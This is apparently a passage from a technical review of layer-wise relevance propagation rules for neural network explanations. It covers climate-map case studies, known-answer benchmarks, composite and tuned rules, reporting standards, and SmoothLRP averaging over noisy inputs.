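Changing the reading direction shows that the stripes don't come from the data. It doesn't show that the network treats all rows equally, because the row-reading network is a different one. Pixels in a bright stripe may affect the output more, so the stripes could accurately describe that network even though they mislead someone studying the images. As with grids, changing the image directly would help to show whether those pixels do have more effect.

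Landt-Hayen and colleagues removed both patterns by discarding the masked pixels, putting the rest in a fixed random order and feeding them in as equal-sized pieces. The equal sizes solve the gateway problem, but the shuffling probably doesn't remove the uneven weights that caused the stripes. Each position within a piece still has its own random weights, and the shuffling scatters their effect over the image, where it looks like noise.

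### A false hotspot south of Africa

The same researchers then turned to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cold counterpart, La Niña. They used monthly maps from 1880 to 2021 that showed how far sea surface temperatures departed from normal. They labeled each map using the average temperature in the Niño 3.4 region of the tropical Pacific. After they left out neutral months, they had 1,041 maps.

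When the echo state network received these maps column by column, relevance was highest in the passage between South Africa and Antarctica, and horizontal stripes appeared again. Climate researchers look for links between distant regions, called teleconnections, and could easily mistake this hotspot for a new one. But the columns that cross this passage contain the fewest ocean points, like the columns at the gateway. When the maps were divided into equal-sized pieces instead, the hotspot and the stripes disappeared, while relevance in the tropical Pacific remained high.

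The fully connected network could also be misleading. With L1 regularisation, its relevance was confined to the Niño region. Without it, training with identical settings produced two kinds of network: one that focused on the Niño region, and one that distinguished El Niño from La Niña using only temperatures elsewhere.

El Niño affects temperatures far outside the Pacific, for example off Angola, so a network can use those instead of the region from which the label is computed. A map from the second kind of network leaves that region blank. It may correctly show what the network uses and still be a poor guide to how the label was defined.

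Landt-Hayen and colleagues see the broader maps of the echo state network as an advantage, because they highlight all the features in the images and might reveal teleconnections. Their own artificial images are a reason for caution, because in the echo state network's maps half of the relevance on the squares went to the right square, which has no connection with the class.

### Is relevance on the right square an error?

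The right square can't separate the classes, but it can still raise the output. Suppose two linear models add up the left square's value, the right square's value and a bias:

Model A: output = left

Model B: output = left + 0.5 × right − 0.5

Both give +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2. In model B, LRP-0 gives the right square a relevance of 0.5 for a class 1 image. This matches the calculation, because setting the square to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. But the square has the same value in every image, so it can't be the reason this image belongs to class 1 rather than class 2.

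A and B have the same error, so which one training reaches can depend on the random initial weights. L1 regularisation favours A because it penalises the unnecessary weight. This fits the table, where the right square has almost no relevance in the regularised networks.

α1β0 can also give the right square relevance when the square has no effect at all. If half of its pixels contribute +0.3 in total and the other half −0.3, setting the whole square to zero changes nothing. LRP-0 gives the square a total of zero, but α1β0 counts only the +0.3. Since Landt-Hayen and colleagues used only rules of this kind and didn't report what happened when they removed the square, we can't tell how much of its relevance was real.

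The wider debate is about suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the class but help the model by cancelling noise in another input. Unlike the right square, a suppressor varies between images and improves the predictions.

Suppose the class signal s is +1 or −1 and a disturbance d varies independently of it. The model takes a = s + d and b = d as inputs and computes a − b, which equals s. The table shows two images of the same class.

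| | a | b | LRP-0: a, b | α1β0: a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, d = 2 | 3 | 2 | 3, −2 | 1, 0 |
| s = 1, d = −2 | −1 | −2 | −1, 2 | 0, 1 |

In the second image, α1β0 gives all the relevance to b, which contains no information about the class. But without b, the output would be −1 and the model would misclassify the image.

Kindermans and co-workers argued in 2017 that most explanation methods fail to separate the signal in an input from the distractor, even for linear regression. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) summarise the argument in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. Kindermans's group proposed PatternAttribution instead, which estimates from the training data how each input varies with the neuron's sum. In the example, a varies with the output and b doesn't, so PatternAttribution would assign all the relevance to a in both images.

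The two approaches have different purposes. A map of where the class information is should give b no relevance, but a map of what the model computes should include b because the model needs it. LRP-0 produces the second kind of map, so the relevance it gives b is not an error. The mistake is to read that relevance as evidence that b is related to the class.

### Known-answer tests of different rules

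Several tests have compared LRP rules, though Landt-Hayen and colleagues didn't. One is in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021), which uses a million artificial sea temperature maps with 458 points each. Each point has its own function of temperature, which is zero when the temperature is at its average. The target is the sum of these functions, so each point's true contribution is known.

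A fully connected network with six hidden layers explained 99% of the variation in the target. Over 100,000 test maps, LRP-0 had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. α1β0 did worse and often gave positive relevance to points that had lowered the output. This didn't happen when the researchers applied α1β0 to a linear model.

Hidden layers matter because they can lead α1β0 to give positive relevance to an input that lowers the output. Suppose the inputs are x = 1 and y = 5, the hidden neurons are h₁ = x + y and h₂ = x, and the output is h₁ − 3h₂. The output is then 6 − 3 = 3, but without x it would be 5. LRP-0 correctly gives x a relevance of −2. α1β0 ignores h₂ because its contribution is negative, so h₁ receives all 3 units of relevance and x gets one sixth of them, or +0.5. In the equivalent linear model, x would have a single weight of −2, and α1β0 would give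 it zero relevance.

In 2022, Mamalakis and colleagues tested LRP rules on a convolutional network that classified 65 × 65 pixel images containing circular and square frames by which shape covered more pixels. Relative to a blank image, every pixel of the shape with more pixels counts for the class, and every pixel of the other shape counts against it. In the examples they show, LRP-0 had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 with this known attribution, while α1β0 had only 0.1 to 0.2 because it gave both shapes the same sign. Using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and α1β0 in the convolutional layers gave correlations of 0.8 to 0.9.

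They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep the predictions exactly the same. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. With all these rules, the bodies of the frames lost their relevance, leaving mostly the outlines, because a zero input contributes nothing. The map didn't change when the lowest layer used a flat rule, which ignores the input values. Even a known answer therefore depends on a baseline, here a blank image, and the usual LRP rules treat zero as blank even when it isn't.

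α1β0 came out ahead in CLEVR-XAI, which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. It consists of computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 objects and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For simple questions, the relevance should fall on one object, which covers 2.6% of the image on average. With α1β0 in every layer, 80% of the relevance did so. A special rule for the pixels raised this to 85%. The ε rule in every layer did very poorly, although the paper gives no figure.

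The reversal makes sense because the frames test checks the sign of the relevance at every pixel, while CLEVR-XAI checks only its location. Arras and colleagues squared the relevance values before adding them up, which removes the sign and gives large values more weight. If 10 object pixels have a relevance of 3 and 90 background pixels have a relevance of 1, the object gets 25% of the total before squaring and 50% after.

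They had chosen this step and each method's settings because they gave the best score on the same questions. Samek also helped invent LRP, as BIFOLD's *Benchmarking neural network explanations* mentions, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful. A new question also changes the activations themselves, so a good score doesn't rule out α1β0's weak dependence on the class.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests explanations on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that produce chaotic motion. The equations give exact derivatives, and multiplying these by the input values gives a reference for gradient × input and LRP. The size of the relevance from gradient × input and the ε and γ rules had a correlation of at least 0.86 with this reference, while the correlation for α1β0 was below 0.86.

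The table compares the four tests. The sea temperature correlations are for a single map and ignore the sign for α1β0. The Lorenz-63 correlation is with the network's gradient × input map, not with the physical reference.

| Test | What it measures | LRP-0 or ε rule | α1β0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea temperatures | Correlation with true contributions | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Circles and squares | Correlation with true signs | 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.2 |
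| CLEVR-XAI | Squared relevance on the right object | Very poor | 0.80 |
| Lorenz-63 | Correlation with gradient × input | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The Lorenz-63 figures partly follow from the definitions, because the ε rule approximates gradient × input in a ReLU network. The α1β0 maps in that study used that rule in only one layer and the ε rule in the others, so changing the rule in even one layer can change the result considerably.

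### What the tests can't show about large image models

These networks are small, and the ranking of the rules may change with size. Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a convolutional network almost twice as deep, though still shallower than VGG-16, to count atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in climate simulations. Its LRP-0 maps were too noisy to interpret, although LRP-0 had done fairly well on the frames.

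The known answer describes the task, but the network may have solved it differently. Mamalakis and colleagues used 450,000 training images to bring the network's solution as close as possible to the known answer, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee a match. The Lorenz-63 network accounted for 99.99% of the variation in its target, yet its explanations agreed least with the physics in the regions where it forecast best. Errors grow slowly in those regions, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong derivatives.

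In one CLEVR-XAI example, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown", and the relevance fell on a small brown cylinder. The map scored zero, although it probably showed why the answer was wrong. Arras and colleagues excluded wrong answers from their scores for this reason, but a network can also give the right answer using the wrong object.

Checking the answer key with another explanation method doesn't solve the problem. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) compares its key with the output of LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images. The two were very similar, but LIME is one of the methods such a key is supposed to test.

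The mismatch is worse in photographs, because a network can reach the right answer in many more ways. In CLEVR-XAI, the background is the same grey surface in every scene, so relevance there is suspect. In a photograph, two networks with the same accuracy may rely on the background to different degrees. A rule could pass every artificial test and still put too much relevance on a photograph's background.

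## Combining rules and choosing their parameters

The speckle of LRP-0 builds up over a long stack of convolutions, while α1β0 loses class-specific information mainly in the fully connected layers. A composite reduces both problems by using α1β0 in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues described the combination of rules that had become common practice by 2019. It uses LRP-0 or the ε rule with a very small ε in the fully connected layers, the αβ rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and a separate rule for the layer next to the pixels. *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models* (Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues, 2021) mentions another combination, with LRP-0 in the top layers, the ε rule in the middle layers and the γ rule in the lower layers.

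### How a composite keeps the class

In the earlier example with two neurons per layer, α1β0 shrank the difference between the cat map and the dog map to a fifth of its size in each layer, while LRP-0 doubled it. The table shows how large a difference of 1 would be after five layers.

| Rules in the five layers | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 in all five | 32 |
| LRP-0 in three, then α1β0 in two | 0.32 |
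| α1β0 in all five | 0.00032 |

The composite keeps a thousand times as much of the difference as α1β0 alone, without the large values of LRP-0.

The order of the rules makes no difference in this small example, but it matters in a real network because α1β0 mixes relevance across the image much more slowly in the convolutions. Relevance that reaches the convolutions at the cat's position mostly stays near the cat. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the composite maps separated the two animals in the photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, although VGG-16 had been trained only on single-label images.

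The signed shares in the fully connected layers don't bring the speckle back, because the output of VGG-16's last pooling layer has only 7 × 7 positions. Neighbouring positions with opposite signs therefore produce broad red and blue areas in the pixel-level map.

If the convolutions use α1β0, a pixel turns blue when it excited a neuron to which the fully connected layers assigned negative relevance, as the dog's fur might do in the map for "tiger cat". A pixel that inhibited a neuron in the convolutions still gets no relevance from that neuron, as under α1β0 alone.

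### What the first layer needs

Zero has a natural meaning in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, because a neuron that outputs 0 has no effect on the next layer. For pixels, the choice of which colour has the value 0 is arbitrary. LRP-0 and the αβ rule still give a pixel with the value 0 no relevance, so if black is 0, a black pixel gets none even when the network detected its darkness. Shifting the pixel values only changes which colour gets no relevance, as in the test with circles and squares.

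The flat rule avoids this by ignoring both the pixel values and the weights. The bounded-input rule, which Montavon and colleagues derived in their 2015 work on deep Taylor decomposition, uses both, along with the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. For a pixel with value xᵢ between lᵢ and hᵢ, it gives

Rᵢ = (xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻) / Σ (xₕwₕ − lₕwₕ⁺ − hₕwₕ⁻) · R

where wᵢ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise, and the sum runs over all pixels h in the window. The formula compares each pixel with the value that would have been worst for the neuron: the lowest possible value if the weight is positive and the highest if it is negative. None of the terms can be negative, so they can't cancel in the denominator.

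Suppose a neuron without a bias has three input pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a relevance of 1.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | LRP-0 | Bounded-input rule | Flat rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (white) | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 (black) | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 (black) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The neuron responds to the contrast between A and B. Turning B white would lower its sum from 1 to 0, as would turning A black. LRP-0 gives B no relevance, while the bounded-input rule gives A and B equal relevance. The flat rule also gives B relevance, but it gives C just as much, although C did nothing to raise the sum.

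If the software subtracts 0.5 from every pixel and adjusts the bias to keep the sum the same, LRP-0 gives 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with the remaining 0.5 going to the bias. The other two columns don't change, as long as the limits in the bounded-input rule shift along with the pixels. Forgetting to shift them is easy and can make terms in the formula negative.

### From fur patterns to outlines

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared three composite maps of the cat and dog: one without the flat rule, one with it in the three lowest convolutions, and one with it in every convolution and pooling layer. The first showed details such as the fur pattern that activates "tiger cat", while the last marked only the cat's general area.

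The architecture of VGG-16 explains the loss of detail. A neuron in the third convolution receives input from a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, and the flat rule distributes relevance regardless of which pixels in the patch mattered. The patch for a neuron in the last pooling layer is 212 × 212 pixels, nearly the whole image. Most of that neuron's relevance still lands near the middle of the patch, because more paths lead there.

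The flat rule also treats all channels alike, so only the total relevance at each position affects the map. A map made with this rule throughout the convolutional part therefore contains at most 49 separate numbers, one for each position in the 7 × 7 grid, spread over 50,176 pixels. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compare it to class activation mapping, an older method that enlarges a coarse grid from the last convolution. The map is smooth because the rule spreads relevance in a fixed way, so its smoothness isn't evidence of how the network processes shapes.

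A coarse map can be enough to show which object mattered, but it can't show whether the network used the cat's fur or its ears. The flat rule is unsuitable for fully connected layers because each neuron would divide its relevance evenly over the whole image, and the map would be nearly blank.

### The first large test of composites

Before 2019, the argument for composites was based on how the maps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how well the maps located objects. They used VGG-16 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and CaffeNet with about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007. VOC images often show several classes, and making a separate map for each class produced about 15,000 maps. They always explained the correct class, whatever the network had predicted.

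A localisation test makes sense only if the networks rely on the objects. To check that they do, the researchers covered either the labelled box or everything outside it with average colours and recorded how the class score changed. Covering the object lowered the score more than covering the surroundings did, especially when the object was small.

This supports their assumption on average, but it doesn't show how much relevance belongs in the box for a given image. Covering the box also leaves a rectangle with the object's size and position, which the network could still use.

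The plain localisation ratio tends to be higher for large objects, since even a uniform map puts 80% of its relevance in a box that fills 80% of the image. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore also multiplied the ratio by the image's area divided by the box's area. A uniform map then scores 1 for any box. A map with 30% of its relevance in a box covering a tenth of the image scores 3, while one with 90% in a box covering 60% scores 1.5. Small objects dominate the average, because the highest possible score is 10 for the smaller box and 1.67 for the larger.

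| Setting | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, plain | VOC, weighted | VOC, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1, flat first layer | 1.902 | 0.714 | 2.716 | 0.532 |
| Composite with α2β1 | 1.797 (see below) | 0.693 | 2.475 | 0.504 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 1.704 | 0.690 | 2.664 | 0.539 |
| Composite with α1β0, flat first layer | 1.704 | 0.690 | 2.598 | 0.535 |
| α2β1 throughout | 1.702 | 0.706 | 1.843 | 0.452 |
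| Guided backprop | 1.640 | 0.710 | 1.943 | 0.470 |
| α1β0 throughout | 1.609 | 0.699 | 1.486 | 0.403 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 1.347 | 0.632 | 2.128 | 0.480 |
| Even map | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 | 0.322 |

Two ImageNet rows in the paper's table are labeled α2β1 throughout, with weighted scores of 1.797 and 1.702. One of them is probably the composite with α2β1 and no flat rule, which appears in the VOC half of the table but is missing from the ImageNet half. The row with the higher score is the more likely match, since composites did best according to the paper.

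On VOC, the composites performed clearly best. α1β0 did even worse there than LRP-0 because its maps don't depend on which object in the picture is being explained. On ImageNet, α1β0 beat LRP-0 because each image has only one labelled class, so a map isn't penalised for ignoring the class.

The ImageNet result is less clear. On the plain ratio, the composites with α1β0 did slightly worse than α1β0 used throughout the network, and guided backprop beat all but one of the composites. The composites' advantage comes from smaller objects. When the bounding box covered at most a quarter of the image, the composite with α1β0 put 35% of the positive relevance inside the box, compared with 31% for α1β0 throughout the network and 40% for the best composite.

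Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning its parameters. That holds for VOC, but on ImageNet the two choices mattered about equally. Switching from α1β0 throughout to the composite raised the weighted score by 0.095, and switching to α2β1 throughout raised it by 0.093.

Using the flat rule in the first layer made almost no difference to the α1β0 composite on ImageNet, because VGG-16's first convolution has 3 × 3 windows, so the rule can move relevance by at most one pixel. A localisation test can't show whether black pixels receive the right amount of relevance if their neighbours lie in the same bounding box.

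The ratio counts only positive relevance, so it may also make α2β1 look better than it is. For example, a map with a relevance of 6 on the object and 4 on the background has a ratio of 0.6. If another rule changes half of the background's relevance from +2 to −2, the ratio rises to 0.75, although the background stands out just as much in the picture.

### Searching 2,592 settings

The composites from 2019 covered only a few combinations. Pahde and colleagues searched more widely in 2023, using the γ rule in a VGG-13 network with batch normalisation. They divided the layers into four groups: convolutions 1–3, convolutions 4–7, convolutions 8–10 and the fully connected layers. Each group could have a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10, which gives 1,296 combinations. They tried each combination with and without canonization, making 2,592 in total.

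The maps were scored on five properties: faithfulness, localisation, sparseness, robustness to small changes in the image, and dependence on the class. The best combination was different for faithfulness, localisation and sparseness, and the resulting maps looked different. All three combinations used a high γ in the lowest convolutions, where it removes noise.

Robustness depended mainly on γ in the lowest convolutions and hardly at all on the other layer groups. How much the maps depended on the class was mostly determined by γ in the fully connected layers. Both findings fit the reasoning behind the composite, which researchers had arrived at by looking at maps. Canonization changed which γ in the lowest layers gave the most faithful maps, so a setting tuned on one form of a network may not suit an equivalent form.

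Most of these results are averages. For each value of γ in one group, Pahde and colleagues averaged the score over all settings of the other three groups, which can hide combinations that work well. Suppose a low γ in one group scores 0.9 or 0.1, depending on another group's setting, while a high γ scores 0.6 either way. The high γ has the better average, but the best combination uses the low one.

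The highest γ tested was 10, so the search couldn't show whether an even higher value would do better in the lowest layers.

### What an evolutionary search found

Zhang and colleagues replaced the grid with an evolutionary algorithm in 2025. The algorithm tries a batch of random settings, shifts towards the ones that score best, and repeats. They used one rule throughout VGG-16 but let its parameter vary by layer, and tuned the settings on 64 ImageNet images.

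Maps tuned for faithfulness and maps tuned for robustness looked alike and covered broad regions, while maps tuned for sparseness traced the edges of objects with sharp red and blue lines. Zhang and colleagues consider this edge detection valuable. But a high β can produce this kind of pattern without any matching change in the network, so a search that favors sparse maps may select an artifact.

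The tuned αβ rule beat Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP-0 on all three measures. The comparison was biased in its favour because the parameter search had optimised those same measures, while the other methods had no tuning.

The reported numbers also call for caution. The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but reports 1.46 for the tuned αβ rule and 2.24 for LIME. Its printed formula for sparseness divides the sum of the absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1 for a map with a single relevant pixel and 10 for a map of 100 equally relevant pixels. The formula therefore gives higher scores to spread-out maps, the opposite of what the text describes, so the software probably computed something else.

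The result for the ε rule is also odd, because its faithfulness after tuning was 0.058, lower than the 0.086 of untuned LRP-0. Since LRP-0 is the ε rule with ε = 0, a successful search should have done at least about as well. The permitted range for ε may have excluded values near zero, or 64 images may have been too few.

### Stability against sensitivity to the class

The best settings may depend on the measure used to compare them, so it would help to know which property each one measures. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, distinguish stability, which means that a method doesn't produce large values that cancel, from sensitivity, which means that it gives different maps for different outputs.

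A matrix turns relevance at the outputs into relevance at the pixels, and its singular values show both how stable the maps are and whether they differ between classes. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks different patterns of starting relevance. If the largest value is small, the maps are stable. If all the others are close to zero, every class gets nearly the same map, which is the rank-one convergence that Sixt and colleagues described.

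Maess and colleagues combine the two in one score by dividing the square root of the sum of the squared singular values by the largest singular value. For the two-neuron network with five layers, the singular values are 1 and the remaining difference in the first table of this section. On a scale from 1 to 1.41, the score is about 1.0000 for α1β0, 1.0005 for LRP-0 and 1.05 for the composite. α1β0 scores badly because one value has nearly vanished, and LRP-0 because one value is much larger than the other.

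They also show how γ controls stability. Let r be the size of a neuron's negative contributions divided by its positive ones. The absolute relevance that the neuron's inputs receive, for each unit of its own relevance, is

1 + 2r / (1 − r + γ)

The product of the largest r in each layer limits how large the values in the map can become. For the neuron with contributions of +3, −2.9 and +0.1, r is about 0.94. The table uses the γ values from the grid search.

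| γ | Absolute relevance passed on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 12.4 |
| 0.25 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 |

Most of the improvement comes before γ reaches 1. Raising γ further adds little stability but keeps moving the rule towards α1β0. This suggests using a moderate γ, at least in a ReLU network, where r stays below 1 at active neurons if there are no biases.

In experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet, Maess and colleagues found that pixel flipping and similar measures only partly capture this trade-off. Their own score doesn't need labelled objects or altered images, which makes it attractive for tuning, but it doesn't measure whether the relevance is in the right place. A method that assigned all the relevance for each class to a different arbitrary pixel would get the highest possible score.

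### A γ that tunes itself

The bounds from Binder and colleagues require γ > r², which makes a single γ hard to choose outside ReLU networks, where r can exceed 1. If most neurons have r = 2 and one has r = 20, most need a γ above 4, but that one needs a γ above 400. Using a γ that large everywhere would bring the rule close to α1β0 for all the other neurons.

Their 2026 supplement includes a self-tuning version of the γ rule called lifted γ, which still takes a nominal value such as 10 or 100. The table compares it with the plain γ rule at a nominal value of 100, using the same ratio as their experiment with β. This ratio is the distance between two averaged gradient maps divided by the distance between two averaged maps from the rule. Each average uses 25 noisy copies. A higher ratio means the rule's averages agree better.

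| Network | Plain γ rule | Lifted γ | α1β0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.2 | 1,141 | 1,549 |
| ResNet-50 | 334 | 434 | 434 |
| SwinV2-T | 642 | 20,413 | 10,757 |

On EfficientNetV2-S, the plain rule was less stable than the gradient, and the tuning fixed this. Much of the gain came from removing extremely large values. When the researchers scaled every averaged map to the same overall size, the figure rose only from 0.2 to 1.4.

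In the ResNet-50 row, lifted γ and α1β0 match to within 0.1%, and they also match closely with 50 or 100 copies. The two rules therefore probably produce almost the same maps. If so, the tuning has removed the instability by giving up what distinguishes the γ rule from α1β0. A stability test can't show whether lifted γ maps still change with the class, so this is worth checking separately.

### Rules from a single principle

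One could try to derive the rule instead of searching for parameters. In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri showed that several LRP rules solve the same problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one place to another most efficiently. Relevance flows from the output to the pixels, and conservation constrains the flow. Among the flows that satisfy this constraint, their principle selects the one closest to a reference, as measured by relative entropy.

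The reference comes from the network's forward pass. A reference made up of the positive contributions gives α1β0 as the solution, one made up of the signed contributions gives LRP-0, and other references give the rest of the αβ family.

This puts the rules in one framework but doesn't determine which one to use. Relative entropy is zero only when a neuron's relevance shares equal the reference shares, so the principle returns whatever proportions the user put in. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a reference. Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework*, reach a similar point with the two-player game described earlier. Gradients and the αβ family correspond to different equilibria, so the user still has to choose one.

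The framework does suggest new rules. One sets α for each neuron to the neuron's value divided by the largest value in its layer. The positive contributions share this fraction of the relevance, and the negative ones share the rest. Gibaru and Nyiri write the two weights as α and 1 − α, both positive, which corresponds to a β between −1 and 0 in the convention used here.

Inputs that inhibit a neuron can therefore get positive relevance. If the neuron with contributions of +3, −2.9 and +0.1 has 30% of its layer's highest value, the −2.9 input gets 0.7 of the relevance and the +3 input gets 0.29, so the input that nearly switched the neuron off looks like its main support. This rule nevertheless had the best faithfulness score of all the rules tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Hidden values in that network can be negative, so the distinction between exciting and inhibiting inputs is less simple than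 in a ReLU network, but the result also shows that a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that the signs of the relevance values are meaningful.

A second new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, compares the flow with the reference at each connection rather than at each neuron. The reference amounts then generally don't satisfy conservation, so an algorithm adjusts them repeatedly until they do. The rule's maps on VGG-16 follow the edges and textures that the lower layers respond to. It is unclear whether this reflects the decision or only the image, as it was for older methods after the randomisation test.

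### When the choice assumes the answer

Huang and colleagues built an interactive tool, VisLRPDesigner, for choosing settings by hand. It combines seven rules in one formula with ten parameters. Users divide a network into segments, set the parameters for each, and compare the maps side by side. The parameters interact in ways that aren't obvious. For example, with the weights set as for LRP-0, both parts of the formula are the same, so changing α and β has no effect as long as α − β = 1.

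The paper argues that there is no best LRP setting, since one user may want to see a dog's eyes and ears and another its body shape. This is reasonable for choosing the level of detail, but the reasoning becomes circular if a user adjusts the sliders until the eyes stand out and then presents the map as evidence that the network relies on eyes. As a partial safeguard, the tool lets users brush over pixels to set them to zero and see how the prediction changes.

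Tuning for localisation has a similar problem, even when it is automated. Suppose a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them. One rule correctly puts 60% of the relevance on the water, while another follows strong edges and puts 80% on the boat. The second rule has the higher localisation ratio, so tuning selects it, and anyone who then uses that rule to check whether the network relies on backgrounds is less likely to discover that it does.

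A map may score well even if it doesn't depend on the network. Pahde and colleagues point out that most labelled objects in ImageNet are near the centre, so maps that all had the same bright spot in the middle would score well. They therefore repeated their canonization experiments on Pascal VOC.

Pixel flipping is less circular because it tests the network directly, but it hardly penalises maps that don't depend on the class being explained. A sounder procedure is to choose the settings with one measure on one set of images, then report other measures on new images. Researchers could also train a second network to rely on a planted background cue and check that the chosen settings reveal it, since settings that merely favour objects would miss the cue.

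### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026) advise publishing a method's assumptions along with the map. This advice is most useful if it also covers how the settings were chosen. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) call a system transparent if its makers disclose enough for others to scrutinise and reproduce it, including the architecture, parameters and preprocessing. They apply this standard to the whole diagnostic system, but an LRP map needs the same disclosure.

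"LRP with α = 2" is far from enough. For VGG-16 with batch normalisation, a full description might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting relevance | Score for "tiger cat" before softmax, 12.4 |
| Fully connected layers | ε rule, ε = 0.1% of each layer's mean activation |
| Convolutions | αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1, with the β term subtracted |
| First layer | Bounded-input rule, limits at black and white after preprocessing |
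| Biases | Included in the denominators |
| Max pooling | All relevance to the largest input |
| Batch normalisation | Merged into the preceding convolution |
| Display | Channels added, then divided by the largest absolute value |
| Choice of settings | Pixel flipping on 500 images not used elsewhere |

Published work often gives incomplete or inconsistent details of its rules and parameters. Kohlbrenner and colleagues specify only that ε is much smaller than 1, although its effect depends on the size of the activations. Pahde and colleagues define their layer groups in the text, but the caption of their example maps gives different groups, which run up to convolution 13 even though VGG-13 has only ten convolutions.

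A complete description makes a map reproducible, but readers also need to know whether the conclusion would hold under a different rule. In Gibaru and Nyiri's comparison of rules on 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the animal's head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as its body, both with α1β0 and with the rule that sets α for each neuron. The two rules treat inhibiting inputs very differently, so this finding is less likely to come from the choice of rule than a finding based on a single map.

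## Averaging maps over perturbed inputs

We can also keep the rule fixed and average the maps it produces for many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Patterns that appear in every map remain in the average, while those that vary from copy to copy largely cancel.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced this idea for gradient maps. In 2021, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, in *SmoothLRP*, applied it to LRP.

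### SmoothLRP on VGG-16

Raulf and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 50 copies of each image and averaged the 50 maps. They tried LRP-0, the ε rule, the γ rule and a composite. They also smoothed Bayesian LRP, which varies the network's weights instead of the image and makes one map for each variant.

Averaging the maps brought "minor improvements" for every rule on a photograph of a castle. The area under the castle became less noisy, and the positive relevance around the castle covered larger, more connected areas, especially with LRP-0 and the ε rule.

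They then compared plain and smoothed composite maps for 300 ImageNet images. Smoothing reduced the background noise for almost all the images and, for some, moved the focus to a different part of the scene. But the six people who chose the better map for each image tended to prefer the plain one if it showed many edges and details, which averaging often removes.

Raulf and colleagues judged the maps by eye and ran neither pixel flipping nor a localisation test. Their results are therefore weak evidence that smoothing improves the explanations, since the smoothed maps may be easier to read without describing the network any better.

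The differences between the 50 maps can also help detect adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. Raulf and colleagues found that relevance varied more between noisy copies of these images than between noisy copies of ordinary ones. A threshold for this variation, based on 20 images and their adversarial versions, detected 138 of 253 other adversarial examples.

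For those 138, they whitened the 1,000 pixels whose relevance varied most and repeated this until the prediction changed. This restored the correct label in 44 cases. They don't report a false-alarm rate for ordinary images, so it is hard to judge how well the threshold works as a detector.

### How many maps are enough

Suppose a pixel's relevance varies between copies with a standard deviation of 10. The average of 25 independent maps then has a standard deviation of 2, and the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 1. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of maps, so halving it takes four times as many. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* notes that precision is limited in practice because people use only a few copies to save computation.

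We don't know the standard deviation before computing the maps. In their 2025 paper on value bounds, Binder and colleagues therefore use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range between the lowest and highest possible values. With m maps, a pixel's average has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within

range × √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

of the value that infinitely many maps would give.

Under α1β0, with a starting relevance of 1, the range is 1. For 50 maps and a probability of 95%, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.19. But a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the average relevance per pixel is about 0.00002. Limiting the error to that average with the same probability would take more than four billion maps.

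The formula is therefore too loose for choosing the number of maps, although it shows what the error depends on. A more practical check is to split the maps in half and see how much the two averages differ.

For the gradient, the range in the formula grows with the size of the weights in every layer, because the derivative multiplies the weights along each path. Doubling one layer's weights doubles the contribution of every path through that layer.

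Under the αβ rule, doubling the weights doesn't change how a neuron's relevance is shared among its inputs. For example, a neuron with contributions of +3, +1 and −1 gives its inputs shares of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 under α2β1. Doubling the weights changes the contributions to +6, +2 and −2, but the shares stay the same. The range of relevance values can still be very wide under α2β1, because positive and negative relevance can grow with depth, but it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

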